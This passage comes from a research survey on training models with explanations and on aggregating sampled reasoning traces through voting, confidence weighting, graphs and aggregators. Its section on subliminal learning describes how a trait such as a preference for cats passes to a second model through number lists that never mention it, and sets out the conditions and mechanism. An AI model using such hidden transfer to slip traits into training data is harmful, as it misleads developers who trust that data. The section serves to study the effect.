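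However, the text before the answer does not have to be valid. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) trained models from scratch on reasoning traces unrelated to the problems they accompanied. These models solved about as many problems as models trained on correct traces, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Perhaps an irrelevant trace does little harm if it is orderly enough for the model to imitate and then ignore when it answers.

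Shah and colleagues also examined the layers inside their receivers. These language models process text in 32 layers, and the state after each layer can be converted into probabilities for the next word. Training with explanations raised the entropy of these probabilities in layers 26 to 31 and usually lowered it slightly in the last layer. The researchers interpret this as more thorough deliberation before a more confident decision. A more mundane interpretation is that a model trained to write sentences still has many possible next words in its late layers, whereas a model trained only on scores can narrow the options to a few digits early. Wadhwa and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in GPT-2, which reached its answer in *earlier* layers after training with reasons. The entropy results are thus weak evidence about why explanations help.

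### Rewarding the explainer for the student's gain

In all these experiments the explainer wrote its reasons without any feedback about whether they helped. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained an explainer specifically to help a student. It receives a problem and the correct solution, and writes an explanation connecting them. A second model, the student, then reads the explanation, and the explainer's reward is

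r = S − λK

S is high when the student, having read the problem and the explanation, gives the correct solution a high probability. By itself, S would reward an explanation that just repeats the solution. K discourages this by measuring, at each word of the explanation, how much the explainer's probabilities for the next word differ from the student's. The student has seen the problem and the explanation so far, but not the solution. If the explainer writes "the answer is 204" in its first line, K is large because the student would have given "204" almost no probability. A step that follows from the previous ones adds little to K.

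Both S and K combine an average over words with the worst single word. One impossible leap therefore still counts in a long explanation.

The explainer had 7 billion parameters and wrote explanations for 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. Cetin and colleagues trained new receivers on either these explanations or edited traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times larger than the explainer, and compared the results. The scores are averages over two mathematics tests and one science test.

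| Training text | 7B receiver | 32B receiver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1's edited traces | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| The rewarded explainer's text | 49.5% | 73.2% |

These leads are small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the difference on it was a single problem for each receiver. With just 1,000 training examples, the leads grew to five or six points. It is still remarkable that a small explainer did this well, since the model it started from could solve only 10% of the AIME problems.

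An experiment run before the explainer was trained with the reward also gives more direct evidence that the reward measures something useful. The researchers sampled 16 explanations of every problem and ranked them by reward. They put the highest-reward explanation of each problem in one dataset, the second highest in another, and so on, then trained a receiver on each dataset. The correlation between a dataset's rank and its receiver's performance was above 0.89. Training on the top-ranked dataset alone gave 90% of the improvement that training on DeepSeek-R1's traces gave. Simply choosing among ordinary explanations may therefore provide much of the benefit.

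This explainer knew the solution, and so did the explainer whose traces did harm in Lee and colleagues' experiment. K may well account for the difference, because it penalizes steps that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

### Traits that the text does not mention

A receiver can also learn things from an explainer's text that are not part of the text's meaning. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one model in a prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a second model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model says "cat" much more often than it did before training.

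Cloud and colleagues also transmitted traits through code and reasoning traces, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes, so the effect could plausibly occur with explanations. But it depends on several conditions:

- The two models normally have to come from the same original model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent in that case. Even then it does not always occur, and Nief and colleagues found it with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not with Llama 3.1.
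- The training data must contain places where the trait changes the next word. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), these are rare, and leaving them out of the training loss mostly removes the effect.
- In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the second model had to be trained with LoRA, and with the right *rank*, a setting that limits how complex a change LoRA can make. Cats worked best at rank 8 and eagles at rank 64, while dolphins never worked. Training all the parameters removed the effect.
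- The prompt at test time has to resemble the one used in training. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) was the same as in training, and in 20% when it was ChatGPT's instead.

Researchers disagree about what the third condition means. Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artifact of LoRA, while *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites another group that also found it only with low-rank training but considers this part of the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes one such mechanism, in which the prompt about cats shifts the first model's activations in a particular direction, and the second model learns a similar shift because that makes the numbers easier to predict. Removing this direction from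 the training data stopped the trait from passing on. However, Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results with OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not disclose the method it uses, so we can't tell whether the LoRA condition holds there.

Several of these conditions are common when models learn from explanations. LoRA is popular because it takes little compute, and the explainer and receiver often share an origin. For instance, Cetin and colleagues' explainer and smaller receiver both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of that receiver's gain could in principle have come from patterns that only a closely related model would pick up. The 32-billion-parameter receiver started from different parameters and still improved by 20 points, so most of its gain probably came from the explanations' ordinary content and form.

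## Does sampling several explanations and voting give a better answer?

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may explain the same patient note in different ways and reach different answers. *Self-consistency* makes use of this variation without any training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It has three steps:

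1. Give the model a few worked examples with their reasoning, so that it also reasons before it answers.
2. Sample many reasoning traces for the new question from this one prompt.
3. Set the reasoning aside and return the most common final answer.

Any rule or model that turns several sampled explanations into one result is an *aggregator*. This one only counts. If the traces end in the answers a₁, a₂ and so on, it returns the answer a with the largest total

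votes(a) = Σ 1[aᵢ = a]

The aggregator never reads the reasons, which matter only because each trace led the model to its answer.

Voting over 40 traces per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The lower figure came from a single trace in which PaLM always chose the most likely next word. PaLM gained only 1.7 points on the everyday questions of CommonsenseQA, and the much weaker model UL2 rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that the many correct ways to reason about a problem all lead to the same answer, while faulty reasoning is less likely to agree.

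### The same accuracy with opposite results

So whether voting works depends on both how common the wrong answers are and how they are distributed. Suppose we ask the explainer for our patient's mean arterial pressure, given her blood pressure of 86/50. The usual estimate is the lower figure plus a third of the difference, which is 62. The explainer gets this right in 40% of its traces.

In one invented case, the incorrect traces contain various arithmetic errors and end in six different values, each in 10% of all traces, so the correct answer gets about four times as many votes as any other. In another, the explainer repeatedly makes the mistake of averaging the two figures, so 60% of its traces end in 68. The table shows how often the vote is right if we break ties at random.

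| Traces | Wrong answers spread over six values | Wrong answers all the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 32% |
| 40 | 99% | 10% |

Voting selects the correct answer if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority. For example, in real samples reported in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%.

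People often justify voting with Condorcet's jury theorem. It says that if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's answer becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which is about a mathematics competition, objects that one model's errors are correlated. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, N attempts are worth only

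N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6. The traces for any one question are sampled independently, but a misleading question affects all of them, which produces the correlation across questions. An obvious remedy is to tell different attempts to use different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. It did not help.

### Varying the prompt and weighting the votes

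In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, an early refinement, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tried to get more out of explanations by changing the worked examples in the prompt. On e-SNLI and two other tasks, PaLM was less accurate when the examples included human-written explanations than when they gave only answers. Replacing these with explanations that PaLM had written itself, and that had led it to the correct answer, often worked better, but the results varied a lot from one explanation to the next.

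The researchers voted over answers from many prompts, which they varied by changing the explanations in the examples or shuffling the order of the examples. Varying the prompts mattered less than sampling the model's new explanations at random. On almost every task, voting worked better with sampled explanations than with explanations built from the likeliest words, and ordinary self-consistency, which samples from one fixed prompt, did about as well as the other methods. On four sets of questions, about sentiment, paraphrases and whether one sentence implies another, PaLM did best with no explanations.

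A plain vote also gives a careless explanation the same weight as a careful one. EASE, which Yu, Shen and colleagues (2023) present in *Explanation-Aware Soft Ensemble Empowers Large Language Model In-Context Learning*, makes two changes. The model scores each explanation e by the probability that it answers yes when asked whether the explanation would help with the question. To show the model what a bad explanation looks like, EASE includes some that led to wrong answers on the labelled examples. It also replaces each vote with the model's probabilities for all the possible answers after reading the explanation. It then chooses the answer y with the largest total

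Σ w(e) · p(y | x, e)

where w(e) is the score and x the question. If an explanation leaves the model 55% sure of shock, it adds 0.55 to shock and 0.45 to no shock, both multiplied by its score, instead of a whole vote to shock. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions for a smaller and a larger version of PaLM 2.

| Method | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 64.9% | 79.3% |
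| Plain vote | 69.2% | 82.2% |
| Vote with scores | 70.7% | 83.2% |
| Probabilities without scores | 71.4% | 83.8% |
| EASE (both) | 71.9% | 84.4% |

Once EASE used probabilities to record how sure the model was after reading each explanation, scoring the explanations for quality added only about 0.6 points, so the scores contributed less than the probabilities. On e-SNLI, both versions of PaLM 2 did better when they answered first and explained afterwards than with voting over several explanations. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning first works badly for some classification tasks.

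Later methods mostly weight votes by the model's confidence in each answer. *Confidence-informed self-consistency*, which Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2025, asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the weight. According to *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026), the method matches the accuracy of a plain vote with over 40% fewer samples on average.

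### One model with reasoning on and off

All these methods either predate the widespread use of long reasoning traces or build on the plain vote. Models that reason at length are more accurate, but their errors could also be more alike. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't settle this, because the two usually also differ in training data and size.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids the problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the parameters. Althoubi tested the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, along with two Olmo 3 models that reason and two Gemma 3 models that do not. Counting each Qwen3 mode separately, eight models each answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 samples. The problems came from five benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME and AMC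 in mathematics; the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro; and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

The *collision index* measures how alike the wrong answers to a problem are. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

C is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose five traces get our patient's arterial pressure wrong. If three give 68, one gives 58 and one gives 74, C = (3 × 2 + 0 + 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.3. If all five give 68, C = 1. The table shows the average C over all problems with at least two wrong samples.

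| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that both modes had got wrong at least twice, and the index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.124. The restriction matters because a model that reasons may get only the hardest problems wrong, and those problems may have more tempting wrong answers. On MATH-500, for example, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 25 problems with reasoning and on 117 without it.

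The evidence is good but not overwhelming, because only six of the ten differences are clearly above zero on their own, and all ten come from two versions of one model family. Althoubi also points out that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers on MATH-500, from 522 to 339 for the 8B model. That is weaker evidence than the index, because a model that makes fewer errors would produce fewer distinct answers anyway.

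### Why voting did not get worse

More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, and at first sight they did. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight gained the four reasoning models 1.1 points on average and the other four models 3.5 points. But the reasoning models had less room to improve. Althoubi divides each gain by the *headroom*, the share of problems the model got wrong with one sample:

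share of headroom gained = (accuracy with 8 − accuracy with 1) / (1 − accuracy with 1)

With reasoning, the 8B version of Qwen3 rose from 94.8% to 96.4%, closing 31% of its gap to 100%. Without reasoning, it rose from 84.4% to 89.4%, closing 32%. The average share closed was 25.0% for the reasoning models and 24.9% for the others. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models closed a larger share, 16.3% compared with 9.1%.

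Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning makes the wrong answers agree more with each other but leaves fewer problems on which they can win the vote. Averaged over the ten comparisons, Qwen3 was right in three or fewer of its eight samples on 37% of problems with reasoning off and 14% with reasoning on, a 2.7-fold reduction. On GPQA Diamond, the reduction was only about 1.4-fold.

The second effect is clear in all ten comparisons, but the damage from the first is less certain. When only a minority of samples were correct, voting still found the correct answer for 9.8% of the reasoning models' problems and 14.4% of the other models' problems. Althoubi predicted a difference in this direction, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10) because the reasoning models had few such problems.

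Voting was also less accurate than longer reasoning here, and it used more tokens. On MATH-500, one sample from the 8B model with reasoning was right 94.8% of the time and used about 5,250 tokens, while a vote over eight samples without reasoning was right 89.4% of the time and used about 9,600.

Althoubi then weighted the votes by each of six signals separately, including the probability the model gave to its answer, the length of the trace and the number of hedging words such as "maybe". A seventh method learned to combine the six. The methods were tested on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

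The average improvement from weighting was 0.6 points on the 90 AIME problems and 0.15 points on the 500 MATH-500 problems. Tests of this size can't reliably detect such small effects, and with only eight samples, few votes are close enough for the weights to change the result. Weighting may still help, but a large gain from these signals looks unlikely.

### When agreement is evidence of a correct answer

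If nine of ten traces end with the answer that our patient is in shock, that agreement doesn't by itself justify 90% confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well agreement predicts correctness, using 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a university course had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1. It measured agreement as the share of 50 samples that gave the most common answer. Higher agreement was associated with correct answers for every model and benchmark, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

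The full GPT-4.1 model was the most consistent, but its accuracy rose the least when its samples agreed. At least 80% of its samples agreed on 77% of the GPQA Diamond results, and it was right on 52% of these, compared with 48% overall. These prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini did reason step by step, it was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed. Agreement among sampled explanations may therefore be a better sign of a correct answer than agreement among bare answers, though the two models also differ in other ways.

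Some of the agreement between sampled answers had nothing to do with the content of the questions. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and both models tested chose option D too rarely, whichever answer was placed there. This is a small number of questions, but a model that tends to avoid D will do so across repeated samples, which makes its answers agree more often whether or not they are correct.

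Guessing also limits how well agreement can identify correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Althoubi estimates how many correct answers are lucky by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of its usable GPQA Diamond answers, where guessing gives 25%. On this assumption, it knew about 18% of the answers, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky. Agreement can't distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. It identified correct answers much better in mathematics, where lucky guesses are rare. For Qwen3 8B on MATH-500, a correct answer had higher agreement than a wrong one 92% of the time with reasoning and 95% without it.

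Errors that a model repeats every time are the worst case for voting. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if 15 further samples all repeat it. As models grew larger, their other errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. A detector based on disagreement between samples did about as well as guessing on these errors, because the samples agreed. Stronger models also repeat many of their errors. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) cites a test by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. In 60% of their errors, they gave the same answer to at least 80% of the rephrased versions of the question.

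Bahuguna also measured how often voting hurts, as it does in our example where most traces give 68. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, answered every question in GPQA Diamond 64 times. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. The table shows how often the most common answer was correct.

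| Share of samples that agreed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Llama was barely better than guessing, and agreement among its samples did not indicate whether its answer was correct. Bahuguna did not settle why, and Althoubi proposes that reasoning concentrates the errors. That can explain only part of the result, because neither of Bahuguna's models has a separate reasoning mode.

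### Confidence in a question and confidence in a sample

Weighted voting compares answers to the same question, so it needs a signal that helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones within that question. A signal can fail to do this even if it identifies which questions are easy. Bahuguna, who credits Taubenfeld and colleagues with this distinction, tested it using the probability that Qwen gave to the letter of its answer. Across all questions, Qwen favored its chosen letter over the next option by odds above about 22,000 to one in 82% of correct samples and 76% of wrong ones. Among samples for the same question, the probabilities did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers. Even samples whose answer differed from the most common one typically had odds of at least 780 million to one. The text before the letter had apparently already determined which letter Qwen would write.

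The explanation itself may be a better guide than a vote to whether an answer is correct. Bahuguna describes work by Iwase and colleagues (2026), who cut off reasoning traces partway and had the model finish them again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, correct traces led back to their original answer more often than wrong ones did. *TrAC* (2026) similarly has the model briefly answer again from within a single trace, because a unanimous vote gives the same confidence to a repeated error as to a correct answer.

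*Cycles of Thought* (2024) defines confidence by the stability of the explanations. It samples explanations e for a question q, gives more weight to those that are logically consistent with the question, and adds up their support for each answer a:

p(a | q) ≈ Σ p(a | e, q) · p(e | q)

An answer gets high confidence if it has likely explanations and the other answers do not. This could help when most traces end in 68 for a reason that contradicts the question. It would not help if the wrong reason fits the question as well as the right one, since a shared misconception can also produce many stable explanations.

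Asking a different model might catch such misconceptions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, and adding a second model's internal states to their detector improved it. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Tan and colleagues found less overlap partly because they used open-ended questions and counted only errors that both models repeated every time, whereas multiple-choice questions give all models the same few plausible wrong options.

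### Gains over plain voting in 2026

Some recent methods reportedly do better than a plain vote. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a model trained to state its confidence answered each trivia question 16 times. The plain vote was right 78.6% of the time, the confidence-weighted vote 79.1%, and the single most confident answer 77.8%. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) used 256 traces per question and found a larger gap between weighting votes and picking one answer. Weighting votes by the rank of their certainty gave 79.6%, while using only the most certain trace gave 73.9%. It seems safer to use confidence to weight votes than to pick one explanation.

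In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro from 40.7% to 42.2%. They sampled 128 traces per question and divided them into 16 groups of eight. A group whose traces agree keeps most of its vote for its own answer, and a divided group passes more of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. On one philosophy question, the right answer won with six groups against ten, because the six had similar reasons and the ten had unrelated ones. The method fails when the traces behind the wrong answer agree more closely than those behind the right one, as they did on an engineering question.

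The comparison somewhat favours the new method because its "plain vote" gave each group one vote, however divided the group was, and counted ties as wrong. An ordinary count of all 128 answers might have narrowed the 1.5-point gap.

These gains are compatible with Althoubi's negative result, since improvements of 0.5 to 1.5 points are hard to detect with a few hundred problems. Larger gains may require information from outside the explainer. *Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) used a separate judge model to read the traces in pairs, and reported more than 20% higher accuracy than weighted voting on mathematics problems chosen because they were hard and had many competing answers.

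## Can the explanations themselves be combined, and not only their answers?

A vote uses only the final answer of each trace, so any correct steps in traces that end wrongly are lost. Suppose we ask again for our patient's mean arterial pressure, which is 62, and get these two traces:

- "The difference between 86 and 50 is 36. Half of that is 18, so the answer is 50 + 18 = 68."
- "The difference between 86 and 50 is 46. A third of that is about 15, so the answer is 50 + 15 = 65."

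The first trace subtracts correctly but takes half instead of a third. The second correctly takes a third, but of the wrong number. Voting on these answers can't produce the correct one, 62, but a reader can reach it by combining the subtraction from the first trace with the fraction from the second.

A vote also records how many traces gave each answer, but not why they disagreed. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tax question about whether Alice is related to Bob under a rule covering children of the taxpayer's brother or sister. Eight of twelve traces wrongly assumed that Alice was the taxpayer and answered no. The other four identified the family relationships correctly and answered yes.

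### One trace for five models

Pal and colleagues, whose receivers answer as though another model's trace were their own reasoning, also built traces that several models write together:

1. Two models read the problem and the trace so far, and propose short continuations of at most 15 tokens.
2. A third model, the evaluator, picks the continuation with the lowest *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For m tokens it is exp(−(1/m) Σ log p(wᵢ)), where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the evaluator gives to the i-th token after reading everything before it.
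3. The chosen continuation joins the trace, and the process repeats until one of the writers ends its reasoning or the trace reaches a length limit.

The evaluator doesn't check whether a step is right. A common mistake can be less surprising than a correct but unusual step, so the method could in principle preserve errors the models share.

The main test used the 100 patient-note questions mentioned earlier, from the MedCalc-Bench benchmark, with stated answers removed from the traces. The table shows the average accuracy across all five receivers, and separate results for the smallest one and for gpt-oss-20b.

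| Trace given to the receivers | Average | Nemotron 1.5B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 10% | 45% |
| Each receiver's own | 32% | 14% | 43% |
| Nemotron 1.5B's | 23% | 14% | 24% |
| OpenThinker 7B's | 24% | 21% | 26% |
| QwQ 32B's | 37% | 34% | 39% |
| DAPO 32B's | 38% | 31% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-20b's | 39% | 26% | 43% |
| Combined (three versions) | 38–40% | 28–39% | 41–45% |

The best combined trace gave 40% and the best single trace 39%. With only 100 questions, that difference could easily be chance, so these results don't show that combining traces beats choosing a good explainer. Combining may be safer if we don't know which explainer is good. OpenThinker's own trace gave only 24%, but a combined trace it wrote with one other model gave 39%. However, QwQ, one of the better explainers, co-wrote all three combined traces and may have supplied most of the useful sentences.

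Weak explainers made strong receivers much less accurate. gpt-oss-20b got 45% with no trace and 24% with Nemotron's, so it followed reasoning that made its answers worse. Strong explainers could also help weak receivers, as QwQ's trace more than tripled Nemotron's accuracy. Some of Nemotron's gains came from copying answers, though. When Pal and colleagues left the stated answers in, Nemotron got 39% instead of 26% with gpt-oss-20b's trace, while the average over all five receivers rose by only two points.

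### Agreement without truth

The agreement mentioned earlier rose from 25% to as much as 66%, but accuracy rose much less. Two models can't both be right more often than the less accurate one is, and average accuracy never went above 40% in these tests. When agreement was 66%, the models must therefore have given the same wrong answer at least 26% of the time.

We should expect this if the receivers follow the text, because one mistake in a shared trace can lead all five to the same wrong value. Agreement among models that have read the same explanation is therefore much weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement among models that worked separately. It does show that the explanation affects its readers consistently, which is what Pal and colleagues set out to measure.

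Their reinforcement learning experiment shows even more clearly that agreement can rise without accuracy. They trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench and gave the traces from before and after training to the same five receivers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training raised the receivers' agreement from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. With Llama 3.2 3B, agreement rose from 25% to 46% and accuracy from 25% to 44%.

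People seem to prefer traces that produce agreement. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated four kinds of trace, and their ratings followed agreement more closely than accuracy, though four kinds are too few to establish a trend. The raters found gpt-oss-20b's traces much less clear than DAPO's, even though the two helped the receivers about equally.

On a second test, in which models had to guess an instruction from five examples of its use, combined traces raised agreement only from 54% to 62%. The accuracies on MedCalc-Bench are also somewhat uncertain, because its creators have since corrected some of the reference answers. Pal and colleagues found the same pattern of agreement on the corrected version, but agreement doesn't depend on the reference answers, so this is weak evidence about accuracy.

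### A model that reads all the attempts

A simpler method is to put all the traces into one prompt and ask a model to write a better solution. This model, the aggregator, is an ordinary receiver that gets eight explanations instead of one. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained such an aggregator, AggLM, from the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

Qwen3-1.7B wrote 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers divided each problem's solutions into 16 sets of eight. The aggregator received a problem and one of its sets, with a warning that any, all or none of the solutions might be right. It then wrote its own solution, and its reward was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if not.

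The aggregator's score depended on which sets it was trained on. It can collect most of the rewards by repeating the most common answer if that answer is right in nearly every set, but if the answer is wrong in every set, the aggregator seldom gets a reward and has little to learn from. Zhao and colleagues kept every set in which the most common answer was wrong and added half as many easy sets, in which it was right. On the 2024 AIME competition, the aggregator scored 70.7% with this mixture, compared with 64.2% without the easy sets, 66.2% with all of them, and 63.6% with no training.

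The next table shows average accuracy on four competitions with 30 problems each. The columns are for different writers of the eight traces, and the aggregator is always the small model.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 33.0% | 57.8% | 7.9% |
| Vote over eight | 42.4% | 65.3% | 12.4% |
| Untrained aggregator | 41.5% | 65.7% | 18.7% |
| AggLM | 46.5% | 68.9% | 19.9% |
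| At least one of the eight is right | 54.7% | 74.1% | 21.9% |

The last row shows the highest possible score for any method that only picks one of the eight answers. With traces from either reasoning model, the untrained aggregator did about as well as a vote, and AggLM did about four points better. AggLM's lead was largest when the most common answer had few votes, and the two methods were about equal when it had many. Extra practice in mathematics explains little of this lead, since training Qwen3-1.7B to solve the same problems directly raised its single-trace average only from 33.0% to 34.5%.

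AggLM's advantage over a vote is largest in the last column, but the model it started from solves more of these problems, 33.0%, when it reasons without seeing any attempts. AggLM, which could also reason before answering, solved 19.9% after reading eight poor attempts. Perhaps it relied on the attempts instead of working through the problems itself. In the main test, it wrote about 3,000 to 3,800 tokens per problem, whereas solving a problem from scratch took more than 10,000.

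Zhao and colleagues also show a geometry problem that AggLM got right although all eight solutions were wrong. In its reasoning, AggLM reached 510, listed 15, 28 and 508 as answers from other solutions, raised the possibility of switching to 508, and kept 510. AggLM did more than vote here, but its reasoning reads mostly like a new calculation, and it is hard to tell how much it took from the eight attempts.

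### Merging the steps into a graph

If an aggregator writes a new solution, that solution is another trace that may be unreliable. Parulekar and colleagues instead keep the original steps and record how many traces contain each. Four small models each write three traces. Another model splits every trace into steps and identifies which earlier steps, or premises, each step depends on. The system then merges steps that mean the same thing, using embeddings to find candidates and a language model to check them.

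Every merged step c gets a weight W(c). For a fact taken from the question, this is α(c), the share of traces that state it. For a conclusion it is

W(c) = α(c) · max φ(h), with φ(h) = the average weight of the premises in h

where h runs over the different sets of premises from which traces reached the conclusion. The answer with the highest weight wins.

Suppose twelve traces about our patient split evenly between shock and no shock. All six "shock" traces conclude that her organs are getting too little blood, because her blood pressure is low (stated in ten traces) and she passes little urine (eight traces). That conclusion has weight 6/12 × (10/12 + 8/12)/2 = 0.375, so "shock" has weight 6/12 × 0.375 ≈ 0.19. Only two of the six "no shock" traces share a reason, which is that the fever explains her fast pulse. All twelve traces mention the fever, so this reason has weight 2/12 × 1 ≈ 0.17,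 and "no shock" has weight 6/12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.08. Shock has the higher weight despite the tied vote because its traces share more of their reasoning.

On 1,619 questions about law, science, medicine, stories and logic, this method was right 69.4% of the time and a vote 69.0%, averaged over three runs. Two methods in which models discuss each other's answers got 69.5% and 70.3%. The margin over voting grew with the number of traces in the one run that varied it, but it was never large:

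| Traces | Vote | Merged graph |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.4% | 67.5% |
| 8 | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 12 | 68.9% | 69.9% |

Over the three runs, the graph corrected a wrong vote 110 times and overturned a correct one 91 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence for a gain is better on the questions about law, science and medicine, where it corrected 58 wrong votes and overturned 33 correct ones. Correct traces on those questions tend to cite the same rules and facts, while in the stories they often reach the answer by different routes, so there is less shared reasoning to count. On tied votes, as in our example, the graph chose correctly 49.4% of the time, against 40.9% for a random choice, but only about one question in twenty was tied.

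These gains required about four times as many tokens as a vote. When a weaker model split up the traces, the method's score fell to 68.3%, below voting. The method is also still a kind of vote, over steps instead of answers. Parulekar and colleagues call the support for a step "corroboration, not verification", because a mistake that several models share gains support just as a correct step does.

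The graph may be more useful as a record of the disagreement. Eighteen student volunteers tried to find the main reason behind an answer and the point where two answers diverged. They were right 82% of the time whether they used the graphs or the vote plus all twelve traces, but they took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graphs, compared with 5.1 with the vote and traces.

A judge can also examine that point of disagreement. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, arrange traces in a tree, where traces with the same first steps share a path until they first differ. At each split, the judge receives the shared steps and the next few steps of every branch, and picks the branch with the best-supported reasoning. They trained the judge on examples where the popular branch was sometimes right and sometimes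 wrong, so that popularity alone would be a poor guide.

The tree beat a vote by about 3.2 points on average across four systems of cooperating models and four benchmarks. A judge that compared the answers without the tree did no better than a vote. The tree's lead over a vote is larger than the graph's, which makes sense if the judge can sometimes recognize a mistake that many of the models share. But the underlying models were small and old, and stronger ones might leave less room for improvement.

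### Training on the traces of a single question

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, present a more unusual method, TTT-Consolidate. It trains the receiver on the traces for a few seconds and then asks the question without showing them:

1. Attach a set of LoRA parameters φ, called an adapter, to the model.
2. Change φ in a few steps that make the sampled traces R₁, R₂ and so on more probable, given the question Q. Each step is φ ← φ − α∇L(φ), where L(φ) = −Σ log p(Rₖ | Q) and α sets the size of the step.
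3. Have the altered model answer Q, with no traces in its prompt.
4. Return φ to its starting values before the next question.

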